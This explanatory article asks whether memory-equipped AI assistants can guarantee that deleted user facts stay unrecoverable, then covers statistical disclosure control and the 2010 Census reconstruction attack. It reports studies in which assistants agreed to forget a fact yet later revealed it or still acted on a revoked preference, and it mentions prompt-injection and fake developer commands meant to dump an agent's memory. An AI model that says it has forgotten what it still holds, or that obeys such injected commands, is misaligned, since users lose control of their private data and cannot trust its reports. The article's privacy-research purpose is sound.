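# Can assistants with persistent memory guarantee that deleted facts about users stay unrecoverable?

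## How does an assistant's memory work, and what can "deleted" mean?

An AI assistant with persistent memory keeps information about its user from one conversation to the next. It combines a large language model, a neural network that produces text, with ordinary software that saves notes, searches them and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. If a user mentions a nut allergy in spring, the assistant can leave nuts out of the recipes it suggests in autumn. OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, gained such a memory in April 2024. At first this was a list of details that ChatGPT saved mainly on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes notes without a request from the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the company's newest memory system is based on this process.

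People tell these assistants about illnesses, debts and family quarrels, and some later want a remark deleted. Removing the remark is the easy part. Much of what the assistant holds about them is text that the model wrote, such as summaries and extracted facts, and that text remains after the remark is gone. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents that carry information across sessions and found far more effort going into accumulating and retrieving that information than into governing it or giving it up.

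### How the memory grows

Different memory packages use much the same loop. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes it for mem0, an open-source package that developers add to their agents. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act, for instance by calling other programs.

When a message arrives, the software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares this embedding with those of the stored memories and retrieves the few closest matches. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists treated as arrows. The software then combines the new message, the last few messages and the retrieved memories into a prompt, the text that the model reads. From this prompt the model writes new memories, which can be single facts,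 corrected versions of older facts, or a summary of the session. The software embeds each new memory and stores the embedding in an index for later searches.

The model then writes new memories from old ones. A search brings last Monday's summary into the prompt from which the model writes this week's profile of the user, so the profile is two or three steps removed from anything the user typed. Ameur and colleagues ran 128 sessions from LoCoMo, a collection of very long two-person conversations, through a pipeline of this kind. The model wrote 967 memories from the 2,795 turns in those sessions.

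A few terms keep the pieces apart. A source record is something the agent received: a user's message, a document, or the result of calling a tool such as a calendar. A derived memory is something that the agent or its memory software made from source records, and embeddings count as derived memories too. The parents of a derived memory are the items that went into writing it, and the record of who descends from whom is the lineage. A source record together with everything derived from it, directly or through intermediate memories, is its closure. Ameur and colleagues write this, for a set $\Phi$ of items, as

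$$Cl(\Phi) = \Phi \cup \{o : Anc(o) \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset\},$$

where $Anc(o)$ stands for all the ancestors of item $o$.

Designs differ in how much original text they keep. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three settings of the same pipeline, which store raw user turns, key personal facts, or one sentence per session. Among the systems tested in *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), MemoryBank keeps every turn along with daily summaries, Nemori rewrites stretches of conversation into narratives, and LightMem condenses its summaries and does not keep the raw text. If a LightMem user asks to have a message deleted, only the model's rewritten version is there to delete. An assistant can also keep rewriting a memory without the user's involvement. In OpenAI's example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in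 July becomes, after the trip, a memory that the user went there in July 2026.

None of this touches the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memory in AI*, call the knowledge in the weights parametric memory and the information outside them contextual memory. The division is easy to see in the way Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, describe one turn of a conversation. Simplified a little, their formula for the reply at turn $t$ is

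$$\text{reply}_t = \text{model}_\theta\big(\text{message}_t,\ \text{recent chat}_t,\ \text{search}(M_t)\big).$$

Here $M_t$ is the long-term memory, and the search fetches the parts of it that bear on the user's message. Once the model has replied, the memory software records what is worth keeping, and $M_t$ becomes $M_{t+1}$. The weights are $\theta$, and $\theta$ carries no $t$: it stays the same from turn to turn while $M$ grows. That makes deletion from memory look much easier than deletion from a trained model. An item in $M$ is a row in a database, and software can find it and remove it. A fact that training has worked into $\theta$ has no address, and getting it out again is the business of a separate field, machine unlearning. (A provider that trains later models on its users' chats can carry a fact from $M$ into $\theta$, but that is a way for the fact to leave the memory store altogether.)

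### Maya's diagnosis

In a made-up example, Maya tells her assistant on 3 March that she has epilepsy and, in the same message, asks for a cake recipe for Sunday. Over the next few weeks, the assistant adds to its memory as usual.

| Date | Kind | What the memory holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Source record | Maya's message: she has epilepsy; she wants a cake recipe for Sunday |
| 3 March | Derived memory | Fact: Maya has epilepsy |
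| 3 March | Derived memory | Summary of the day: an epilepsy diagnosis, a cake for Sunday |
| 6 March | Source record | Calendar entry, fetched by a tool: appointment at a neurology clinic |
| 9 March | Derived memory | Profile entry, written from the summary: bakes at weekends, has epilepsy |
| 12 March | Source record | Message asking for a reminder to take lamotrigine twice a day |
| 20 March | Source record | Message mentioning that she has stopped driving |

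Every line also has an embedding in the index. The closure of the 3 March message consists of the message, the fact, the summary, the profile entry and their embeddings. It does not include the clinic appointment, the prescription reminder or the note about driving, because they reached the agent separately. None of these three contains the word epilepsy, and each could have another explanation, since people also see neurologists about migraine, lamotrigine also treats bipolar disorder, and people give up driving for many reasons. Together, though, they leave little doubt that the user has epilepsy.

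On 2 May Maya writes: please forget that I have epilepsy. (Not every product would have kept the diagnosis to begin with. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), Claude, the assistant of the AI company Anthropic, leaves health concerns out of its memory unless the user switches such storage on.)

### Four levels of deletion

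Maya could mean, at a minimum, that the assistant should stop bringing the fact up. This is answer-level deletion, in which the assistant no longer states the fact when asked. A provider can largely achieve it without removing anything, by telling the model to avoid the subject. ChatGPT has a control labelled "Don't mention this again", and OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that it does not delete the original source. Builders of memory systems also often use "forget" in this weak sense. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, defines forgetting as making a memory less detailed or less likely to come up while some version of it remains in storage, and deletion as changing what is stored or recoverable.

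An assistant's failure to mention a fact is weak evidence that the fact is gone. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, gave agents a piece of information and then told them to forget it. The instruction seemed to work when they tested it with one ordinary task-like question, but when they tried six differently worded probes on the same agent, the information came out every time. An assistant can also keep mentioning a fact after agreeing to forget it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, removed a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot and asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot agreed, but referred to the fact later in the same chat because the chat history still contained it.

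Storage-level deletion is stricter and requires that nobody can read the deleted record from any file, index or backup. An assistant that never mentions Maya's epilepsy can still fail this requirement, because databases commonly delete an entry by marking it as deleted and skipping it in searches. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 records into ChromaDB, a database for embeddings, and deleted 500 of them through its normal interface. Queries for the deleted records returned nothing, but the files on disk had not shrunk, and the researchers read all 500 embeddings directly from the index file. They then used Vec2Text, a model that turns embeddings back into text, to recover part of what the records had said.

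Given that result, storage-level deletion has to remove a record's own embedding along with its text. Although an embedding is a derived memory, Maya's message does not count as deleted at the storage level if someone can rebuild it from an embedding left in the index.

Suppose the provider overwrites the 3 March message and its embedding, and the last backup containing them expires. The summary of 3 March still mentions an epilepsy diagnosis. So do the extracted fact and the profile entry, which are separate items with their own rows and embeddings. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "exact source-record deletion" to mean that the addressed record and its text are gone, which leaves open whether anything derived from it survives. In an example from Ohrimenko, the surviving copy is less obvious. A user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris, and later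 deletes that message and the bot's acknowledgement. Two of the bot's later replies, written with the Paris message in its context, still contain enough to work out where the user lives.

What Maya probably expects is closer to derivation-level deletion, under which nothing that the record influenced remains and the memory is as if the record had never arrived. Yao and colleagues turn "as if it had never arrived" into a definition by way of a twin. Let $o_1, \ldots, o_T$ be everything the agent has received, and let $z$ be the item to forget, which came in at step $\tau$. The twin is an agent that received exactly the same sequence, except that $z$ is missing from $o_\tau$. If $R_T$ is the real agent's state and $R_T^{-z}$ the twin's, a deletion procedure $U$ is exact when

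$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}.$$

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the requirement is looser for them. The cleaned agent's future behaviour may differ from the twin's by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

Ohrimenko's definition instead specifies a set of records to remove. To delete a message, the system removes it, every reply that the model wrote with that message in its prompt, every reply written with one of those replies in its prompt, and so on, and keeps the rest. The two definitions give different results for Maya's cake. Removing the whole set deletes the summary of 3 March, including the cake, whereas Maya's twin would have a summary for that day that mentions only a cake. To match that summary, the system has to rewrite Maya's from what remains. Saleh and colleagues include a procedure for this, which withdraws every summary whose recorded sources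 include the deleted record and rebuilds it from the other sources.

Both definitions cover a deleted fact's influence, not only its wording. Yao and colleagues also tested agents after removing the source text of a preference that the user had revoked. The agents never produced the forbidden words, but they still acted on the preference in 80% of episodes because the model's own summary had paraphrased it. Similarly, if the model had responded to Maya's diagnosis by writing a profile entry that advised against late nights, a search for "epilepsy" would not find that entry.

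If deletion of this kind works perfectly, Maya's assistant ends up in the same state as an identical assistant that was never told about her epilepsy. That assistant would still have received the clinic appointment, the lamotrigine reminder and the message about driving, so by definition Maya's assistant keeps them too, and it can still work out from them that she has epilepsy.

Inference-level deletion means that the fact cannot be worked out from the memories that remain. Xie and colleagues include this requirement in their task definition, which says the information must be neither retrievable nor inferable from memory after the request. According to Zhang and colleagues, the system must remove every statement of the fact and break every combination of other records that would be enough to imply it. For Maya, deleting the lamotrigine reminder might be enough, or the system might have to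 delete two of the three clues, depending on how good the reader is at guessing.

"Cannot be worked out" is the loosest of the four definitions because a fact can be worked out with more or less certainty. A single neurology appointment makes epilepsy more likely, though nowhere near certain. Taken literally, inference-level deletion would forbid even that small shift, and almost everything in Maya's memory would have to be deleted. A usable version needs some limit on how much a reader may learn about the deleted fact.

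Deletion that meets a higher level does not necessarily meet the lower ones. Ohrimenko's definition covers the whole chain of derived replies but does not require physical deletion. It requires only that the model never again receive the messages in its prompt, so the text could stay on a disk for years. Even a perfect derivation-level deletion can fail at the answer level. If someone asks Maya's cleaned assistant whether she might have a neurological condition, the model may well combine the appointment and the tablets and answer yes.

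### Deleting a record and deleting a fact

"Delete my message of 3 March" refers to a single item, while "forget that I have epilepsy" refers to information that may appear in any number of items. In a simple example from Ameur and colleagues, a user tells her assistant a door code in two separate messages, so forgetting one message does not remove the code. Deleting a whole message can also remove too much, as when Maya loses a cake recipe she never asked to delete. Yao and colleagues avoid this by defining the twin's input as the original message with the sensitive part removed and the rest kept word for word.

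Xie and colleagues built a benchmark, Bemula, around the variety of things that people might want forgotten, and they sort requests into six types. Put in Maya's mouth, they would sound roughly like this:

- factual: forget that I have epilepsy;
- compositional: forget the diagnosis, and also which clinic I go to;
- semantic: forget everything medical;
- inferential: forget that I have epilepsy, where she never said so and the assistant could only have concluded it from the tablets and the driving;
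- temporal: forget what I told you in the first week of March;
- replacement: it turned out to be migraine, so remember that instead.

These need quite different operations. The semantic request would sweep away the appointment and the reminder, which the factual one leaves alone. The temporal request is nearly a request about records, since a date picks out items directly, although the profile entry of 9 March falls outside the first week and still repeats the diagnosis. For the inferential request no record states the fact, so a system that looks for a matching record to delete will not find one. (Bemula tests only whether the conclusion is gone in these cases. It does not check whether the underlying facts survive, which leaves open how much a system should give up to get there.)

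Most memory software deletes or overwrites individual entries, but users mostly think in facts. So some step has to translate a sentence like Maya's into a list of entries, and every level of deletion depends on that list being right.

### Who might try to recover it

A deletion claim also depends on who is looking. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, propose a requirement that they call verified forgetting, and it forces whoever makes the claim to specify this. For each target $X$ that a user has asked to delete,

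$$\Pr_{q \sim Q_X}[\text{Expose}_X(q, F_X(M_t)) = 1] \le \varepsilon.$$

The tester applies the deletion $F_X$ to the memory $M_t$, draws probes $q$ from a stated collection $Q_X$, and checks whether any of them exposes the target. The chance of exposure must stay below a tolerance fixed before the test. This bound holds only for the stores, access and probes the tester declared. For example, passing a test that uses chat messages as probes doesn't show that the target is safe from someone who steals the hard disk.

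The weakest attacker can only chat with the agent. This could be Maya's partner using her unlocked phone, a colleague in a workspace that shares one assistant, or a web page with hidden instructions that the agent reads while running an errand for her. Chen and colleagues model this attacker with three kinds of message: a direct question, an open request to report what the agent recalls about the user, and a fake developer command to dump its memory. Xie and colleagues use five, including role play, guessing with yes-or-no questions, and questions that need several steps of reasoning. This attacker sees only what the memory search fetches and the model repeats, but can keep trying.

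Someone who obtains the stored files does not need to go through the model. Chakraborttii and colleagues consider a person who can read the raw storage but has no decryption keys: a database administrator, an employee of the cloud company, or a stranger who finds a misconfigured bucket or an old backup. This attacker needs to copy the index file only once, and the copying does not appear in the logs of the database's query interface. The attack works only if the store is unencrypted, because encrypted files are unreadable without the keys.

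Ameur and colleagues plan for a stronger attacker, who holds every file the system ever wrote, including old backups and rows the database had supposedly discarded, and who later also obtains the keys then in use. This could happen through a stolen laptop, a seized server, a court order or a compromised operator. The system can defend against this attacker only because keys destroyed before the theft are out of reach. If someone steals Maya's data in June, they get the keys that exist in June. They don't get a key the system destroyed on 2 May, so they can't read the old backups that need it.

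Any of these people might have outside knowledge. Maya's brother saw her collapse at a wedding, and her employer has the dates of her sick leave. The remark about driving may be enough on its own for them to infer the deleted fact, and a system that inspects only its own store cannot tell whether it is. Benchmarks tend to exclude outside knowledge on purpose. Zhang and colleagues checked that a model given only their questions and answer options, with no memory to read, recovered none of their 456 secrets. That is the right way to measure what the memory reveals, but it makes their figures a poor guide to what Maya's brother could infer.

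The provider runs the software and handled Maya's message as readable text on the day she sent it. Ameur and colleagues exclude from their guarantee the contents of working memory at the moment of deletion and any copy made before the request. Encryption therefore does little against a provider that intends to keep the data or routinely keeps some of it. OpenAI, for example, says it may retain logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Maya has to rely mostly on the provider's word and whatever law or audit stands behind it.

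The table has a row for each attacker and a column for each level. Each cell lists what could still reveal Maya's diagnosis if deletion reached only that level and all those to its left.

| Attacker | Answer level | Storage level | Derivation level | Inference level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can only chat with the agent | The message, through an oblique question | The summary or profile entry, through an oblique question | The three clues | Nothing in the memory |
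| Has the files, no keys | The message, if unencrypted | The fact, summary and profile entry, if unencrypted | The three clues, if unencrypted | Nothing in the files |
| Has the files and the current keys | The message | The fact, summary and profile entry | The three clues | Nothing in the files |
| Has outside knowledge as well | The message | The fact, summary and profile entry | Perhaps a single clue | Perhaps a memory that looks harmless alone |
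| The provider | The message | The fact, summary and profile entry | The three clues, and copies outside the store | Copies outside the store |

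## How are withheld figures recovered from published statistics?

Statistical agencies have dealt for decades with the problem behind inference-level deletion, which is that someone may be able to work out a missing fact from the facts that remain. A national statistics office collects answers from people and companies, promises to keep each one confidential, and publishes totals. If a total would reveal a single answer, the office leaves it out of the table. Readers can then try to calculate the missing total from the published figures. The methods for preventing this are called disclosure limitation or disclosure control.

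### Which figures agencies withhold

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a disclosure when someone learns from released data something they did not already know about another person or organisation. Publishing a total can cause a disclosure when the group it covers is very small. The chapter *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a region with only one mining company. If a statistical agency publishes the turnover of the region's mining sector, a rival in a neighbouring region that knows who operates there learns that company's turnover. If the region has two mining companies, each can subtract its own turnover from the total to get the other's.

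Many countries legally require their statistical agencies to prevent this. The US Census Act, quoted in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018), bars the Census Bureau from any publication that would identify the data of a particular person or establishment. Agencies also have a practical reason to prevent it, since a company that finds its own turnover in a table may refuse to answer the next survey or may give wrong figures.

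So agencies withhold any figure that rests on too few respondents, usually fewer than three. Counting respondents does not catch everything, though. Suppose a turnover figure of 100,000 covers many firms, of which the largest contributed 50,000 and the next largest 49,000. The smaller of these two subtracts its own 49,000 and concludes that its rival's turnover is at most 51,000, an estimate only 2% too high. Hundepool and colleagues therefore recommend the $p\%$ rule, which withholds a total $X$ with largest contributions $x_1$ and $x_2$ whenever

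$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1.$$

The left side is the error in the runner-up's estimate of the leader's value. Here it is 1,000, so the agency withholds the figure for any $p$ above 2. The agency also has to keep $p$ secret, because a firm that knows $p$ can use the fact that a total was published to tighten its estimate.

### Why one gap is not enough

Here is an invented table of employees in two towns and two trades.

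| | Brewing | Bottling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| South | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Total | 37 | 38 | 75 |

Suppose one firm employs all twelve brewers in North. The agency has promised not to reveal the firm's size, so it leaves the 12 blank, which is called suppression. But readers can still recover the figure by subtracting the published 30 from the published total of 42. Fellegi and Phillips (1974), in *Statistical Confidentiality*, call this residual disclosure, meaning that a withheld figure can be worked out by combining published figures that don't reveal it individually.

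The usual fix is complementary suppression, which withholds other figures that are harmless in themselves to protect the sensitive one. If the agency also hides the 30, the brewing column still gives 37 − 25 = 12. If it hides the 25 as well, a reader can use the published 8 to get 38 − 8 = 30, and then 42 − 30 = 12. Subtraction stops revealing the 12 only when all four inner figures are withheld.

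Even then, the reader can work out a range for each hidden figure. Let $x$ be the number of brewers in North. The totals fix the other three cells as $42 - x$ bottlers in North, $37 - x$ brewers in South and $x - 4$ bottlers in South. A headcount can't be negative, so $x$ lies between 4 and 37. Agencies have to check this range too because, as the software manual *Producing Safe Tables* explains, a narrow one would let a reader estimate the hidden figure rather precisely. A range of 4 to 37 is wide, but the agency had to withhold every figure in the body of the table to achieve it.

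This protection also holds only for readers who know nothing else. All four withheld cells depend on the same $x$, so anyone who knows one can work out the rest. If a single plant employs all eight bottlers in South, its manager knows that $x - 4 = 8$ and can calculate the other three figures, which are 12, 30 and 25. The agency can't do much about this, since it can't hide the plant's headcount from its manager.

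In a larger table, it is hard even to tell whether the right figures have been withheld. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (1994), a primer for US federal agencies, illustrates this with made-up counts of delinquent children by county and by the education of the head of the household. Letters stand for withheld figures.

| County | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
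| Alpha | 15 | a | b | c | 20 |
| Beta | 20 | d | e | 15 | 55 |
| Gamma | f | 10 | 10 | g | 25 |
| Delta | h | 14 | 7 | i | 35 |
| Total | 50 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 135 |

Every row and every column has at least two withheld cells, so subtracting the published cells from a single total doesn't reveal any of them. But one can be recovered by adding the Alpha and Beta rows and subtracting the Medium and High columns. The totals give 20 + 55 − 35 − 30 = 10. The withheld cells a, b, d and e cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, and the remaining published cells come to 50 − 41 = 9. So c = 1, and there is exactly one such child in Alpha whose household head has a very high level of education. A different pattern that does protect the small counts also withholds nine of the sixteen cells. Agencies use optimisation software to choose the pattern.

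Fellegi (1972) proved a general necessary and sufficient condition for residual disclosure. It uses the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that carry independent information. In a simple version, each row represents a published figure and shows which unknowns it adds up. If adding a row for the withheld figure does not raise the rank, a reader can calculate that figure by adding and subtracting published ones. In the table of towns and trades, the four row and column totals have rank 3, because any three of them imply the fourth. Three independent equations in four unknowns leave one free number, $x$.

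That simple version ignores everything else a reader knows about counts, for instance that they are whole numbers. Fellegi and Phillips give a neat case in which this matters. An agency coarsens a small table by rounding every entry to the nearest multiple of five:

| | First column | Second column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second row | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | 5 |

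A printed 0 stands for 0, 1 or 2, and a printed 5 for anything from 3 to 7. Both row totals are printed as 5, so each row has at least 3 people and the table has at least 6. The two cells in the first column are at most 2 each, and the second column's total is at most 2, so the table also has at most 6 people. The total is therefore exactly 6, which is only possible if both cells in the first column are 2 and both in the second are 1. The reader can recover every original count even though all four cells are printed as 0.

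Because predictable rounding was the weakness, Statistics Canada rounded counts at random for the 1971 census. A count that exceeded a multiple of five by $r$ was rounded up to the next multiple with probability $r/5$ and otherwise down. The agency had little choice by then because its new software let users order tables for any area they could outline on a map, and Fellegi and Phillips judged it computationally impossible to test each order against everything already published.

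### Differencing

A simpler attack becomes easy when people can order tables on demand. Suppose Maya's employer reports that 14 of its 600 staff have a neurological condition. Maya joins, nothing else changes, and the next report gives 15 of 601. Neither count is small enough to be withheld under any small-count rule, but subtracting one from the other reveals that Maya has a neurological condition.

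Differencing recovers a withheld figure by subtracting one published figure from another, and it works even if nobody joins or leaves the population. In the handbook's chapter *Frequency tables*, one table for an area shows 6 men who work fewer than 20 hours a week, and another, with slightly different bands, shows 7 who work fewer than 25. So exactly one man there works between 20 and 24 hours. Subtracting the counts for two areas with slightly different boundaries likewise gives counts for the sliver between them. Agencies reduce the risk by using the same standard bands in every table. Suppression is a poor defence because it leaves in print the large totals that make the subtraction possible.

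Attackers can now use software to recover withheld figures instead of finding the right subtraction by hand. *Generate-then-Verify* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) treats published counts as constraints. Its program finds up to 100 complete datasets that fit all the counts and keeps only the claims that are true in every one, such as "exactly one household here has these features". For each remaining claim, it then searches for a dataset that fits the counts but makes the claim false. If none exists, the claim must be true of the real data.

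One study tested a reconstruction program on a synthetic stand-in for the household records of the 2010 US census, one small block at a time, with 621 published counts per block and ten attributes per household. For every block, at least two different datasets fitted the counts, so nobody could have reconstructed any block completely. Yet in about 40% of the blocks, the program proved that exactly one household had a particular combination of eight attributes. With six attributes, the share was over 80%. Published counts can therefore reveal some facts with certainty even when they don't determine the whole dataset.

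### How much error would stop reconstruction?

Rounding and suppression are particular ways to blur a table, and a defender might hope for a cleverer one. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors have to be, whatever method produces them. Their database could hardly be simpler. It has $n$ people, and for each person $i$ a single yes/no fact $d_i$, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. An attacker names any group $q$ of these people and asks how many in it are a yes. The answer $a_q$ may be wrong by up to $E$:

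$$\Big|\,a_q - \sum_{i \in q} d_i\,\Big| \le E.$$

An attacker with unlimited time who asks about every possible group can recover the facts of all but at most $4E$ people, where $E$ is the largest error in any answer. In a database of 1,000 people where every answer may be off by up to 10, the attacker can recover the facts of at least 960. To prevent this, the errors have to be proportional to the size of the database.

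The proof starts with the attacker choosing any list of zeros and ones that agrees with every answer to within $E$. At least one such list exists, because the true list qualifies. Consider the group of people whose true value is one but who are marked zero on the attacker's list. The attacker has asked about every group, including this one. The group's true count is its full size, and its count on the attacker's list is zero. Both counts are within $E$ of the same answer, so the group has at most $2E$ members. By the same argument, at most $2E$ people are wrongly marked one, so the list contains at most $4E$ mistakes.

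Errors proportional to $n$ are the worst case, because someone who has never seen the data can answer every question with half the size of the group and be off by at most $n/2$.

An attacker can't ask about every group, since for 1,000 people the number of groups has 302 digits. The other half of the theorem concerns attackers with a feasible amount of time, and for them the threshold falls to the order of $\sqrt{n}$. The attacker asks about roughly $n(\log n)^2$ groups chosen at random. Linear programming, a standard method for solving large sets of inequalities, then finds a number between 0 and 1 for each person such that all the sums fit the answers, and the attacker rounds each number to 0 or 1. If a candidate list is wrong about a good share of the people, its mistakes partly cancel within any one group, but they typically still leave the sum off by around $\sqrt{n}$. When $E$ is well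 below that, each random group has a fair chance of ruling the candidate out, and after $n(\log n)^2$ groups almost certainly every bad candidate has been ruled out.

For 10,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, or 1% of the database. For a million people, it is 0.1%. Noise of that size need not ruin a statistic, since a random sample of $n$ people already varies by about as much. According to *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), noise below $\sqrt{n}$ is enough to be safe when the number of questions stays well below $n$.

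No single answer in this attack looks dangerous, because each is an inexact count over about half the database, and no rule about small groups would block it. Together, too many answers that are too accurate destroy privacy, and an agency that checks its tables one at a time won't notice. Abowd and Schmutte write that the theorem "sounded the death knell" for the traditional methods. This slightly overstates the result, because the theorem covers questions about arbitrary groups, whereas agencies publish counts by town, age and trade. Whether reconstruction works on real tables depends on how varied they are, so the US Census Bureau eventually tried it on its own.

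### Differential privacy

The theorem gives a limit on what a defender can get away with but no recipe for staying on the right side of it. The recipe most in use is differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. They put the requirement on the procedure that produces the answers. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two databases that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person's record. Then $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair, whichever of the two comes first, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

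$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S].$$

So no output may be much more likely with a given person's record than without it, and the privacy loss, $\varepsilon$, sets how much more likely it may be. Suppose an observer knows everything in the database except whether it includes Maya's record, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. The table shows the most that one output can change that observer's belief. The last column is the spread (standard deviation) of the noise that the simplest method adds to a count. This method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with scale $1/\varepsilon$ because one person can change a count by at most one.

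| $\varepsilon$ | Largest ratio of probabilities | Belief can rise from 50% to at most | Spread of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.3 |

The definition does not determine which row to choose. Dwork and colleagues leave that to policy, and Abowd and Schmutte treat it as a choice society makes between accurate statistics and privacy.

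Suppression and ordinary rounding don't satisfy ε-differential privacy for any $\varepsilon$. They are deterministic, so if adding one person's record changes the published table, the new table has probability 1 with that record and 0 without it. The definition requires these probabilities to be within a factor of $e^\varepsilon$ of each other, which is impossible when only one is 0. The Canadian census's random rounding fails too. It rounds a count of 6 to 10 one time in five but always leaves a count of 5 unchanged, so a reader who sees a 10 can rule out 5.

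Three properties make the definition practical. Nothing that anyone does to an output afterwards weakens the guarantee, even with outside information that turns up years later. That disposes of clever combinations of published figures, as long as the agency accounts for all of them, and the accounting is easy because privacy losses add up. If answer $i$ has privacy loss $\varepsilon_i$, then all $k$ answers together have at most

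$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k.$$

Fifty answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each add up to $\varepsilon = 5$, which takes the observer from the first row of the table to the last. An agency can therefore set a total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when it reaches that total. It can also publish the whole method except the random numbers, whereas the $p\%$ rule depends on a secret. The values of $\varepsilon$ add up across organisations too, so if two hospitals with some of the same patients each publish at $\varepsilon$, those patients face at most $2\varepsilon$. In Maya's workplace, if each of the two health totals had its own noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the difference between them would have a spread of 20, which is plenty to hide one new colleague.

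The third property, group privacy, is that protection weakens as the number of records grows. If a procedure limits the privacy loss for one record to $\varepsilon$, the limit for $k$ records together is $k\varepsilon$. In the table of towns and trades, noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ would protect each of the twelve brewers in North, but the secret was the size of their firm. For the firm the limit is 12, which allows a probability ratio of more than 160,000. To give the whole firm the protection of $\varepsilon = 1$, the agency would need noise with a spread of 17 on a figure of 12. The same applies to a fact divided among several records. If each of Maya's memories counts as one record, the limit for her three clues is three times the limit for one, which matters for any plan to add noise to an agent's memory.

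Differential privacy is also designed to allow some inferences. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an acquaintance knows to be a smoker. A differentially private study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the acquaintance concludes that Alice is at high risk. The acquaintance has learned about Alice's health from the study, but the conclusion would have been the same if she had never taken part. Differential privacy compares the study's results with those it would give without her record, just as derivation-level deletion compares Maya's assistant with a twin that never received her message.

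*Statistical Disclosure Limitation* also doesn't count this kind of inference as disclosure, and its example is guessing someone's income from the price of their house. One reason is that people use statistics to learn how things like income and house prices are related, so an agency that counted every inference as a disclosure could publish nothing. Another is that such guesses are often inaccurate for any particular person. Neither reason helps Maya much, because her three clues are facts specific to her.

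## What did the reconstruction of the 2010 US Census show?

The US Census Bureau tested whether reconstruction works on real tables by attacking those it had published from its 2010 census of 308,745,538 people. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack in full. John Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist, and his co-authors were Bureau employees or contractors. The results led the Bureau to build a new system for the 2020 census, but many users of the Bureau's data disliked that system. In June 2026 the US government banned the new system's methods.

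### How the Bureau protected the 2010 census

After editing the responses and filling in the gaps, the Bureau swapped some households. Its software looked for pairs of households that agreed on a few characteristics, such as the number of members, and exchanged their recorded locations. It concentrated on households that stood out where they lived. The Bureau kept the algorithm and the share of households it swapped secret, because an attacker might have used these details to undo the swaps. Swapping is weak because it leaves most records unchanged. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) point out in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* that if an agency swaps one record in ten, an attacker can be at least 90% sure of any given record.

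The Bureau made two kinds of product from the swapped file, under different rules. Researchers could get individual records, but only a 10% sample, with some values altered and no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. The tables had none of these limits and covered single census blocks, the smallest areas on the Bureau's map, which can have just one resident. The Bureau grouped ages in most of the block tables, but otherwise relied on the idea that counts are safer than records because they combine people. If someone could turn the tables back into records, the Bureau would in effect have published the file that its own rules kept confidential.

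### From tables to records

Abowd and colleagues used only 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which contain about 5 billion independent figures for inhabited areas. They treated each figure as an equation. For one block, let $n_{s,a,r,h}$ be the number of residents of sex $s$, age group $a$, race $r$ and ethnicity $h$, which in the US census means Hispanic or not. The block tables together distinguish 38 age groups and 63 combinations of races, so each block has 2 × 38 × 63 × 2 = 9,576 unknowns, nearly all of them zero. The table of sex by age gives equations of the form

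$$\sum_{r,h} n_{s,a,r,h} = \text{published number of people of sex } s \text{ and age group } a,$$

and the other tables give sums over other combinations. Every unknown has to be a whole number and can't be negative. Optimisation software then searches for values that satisfy all the equations at once, and each solution amounts to a list of people.

Some blocks can be reconstructed without the software. A block in Yankton, South Dakota, had one resident. One table shows that this person was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he wasn't Hispanic. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, too many to work out easily by hand, but the software showed that only one list of 16 people fits the tables. Twelve of them were Black, and the only man aged 67 to 69 was White. Anyone who knew that a man of about that age lived at an address on the block could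 learn his race.

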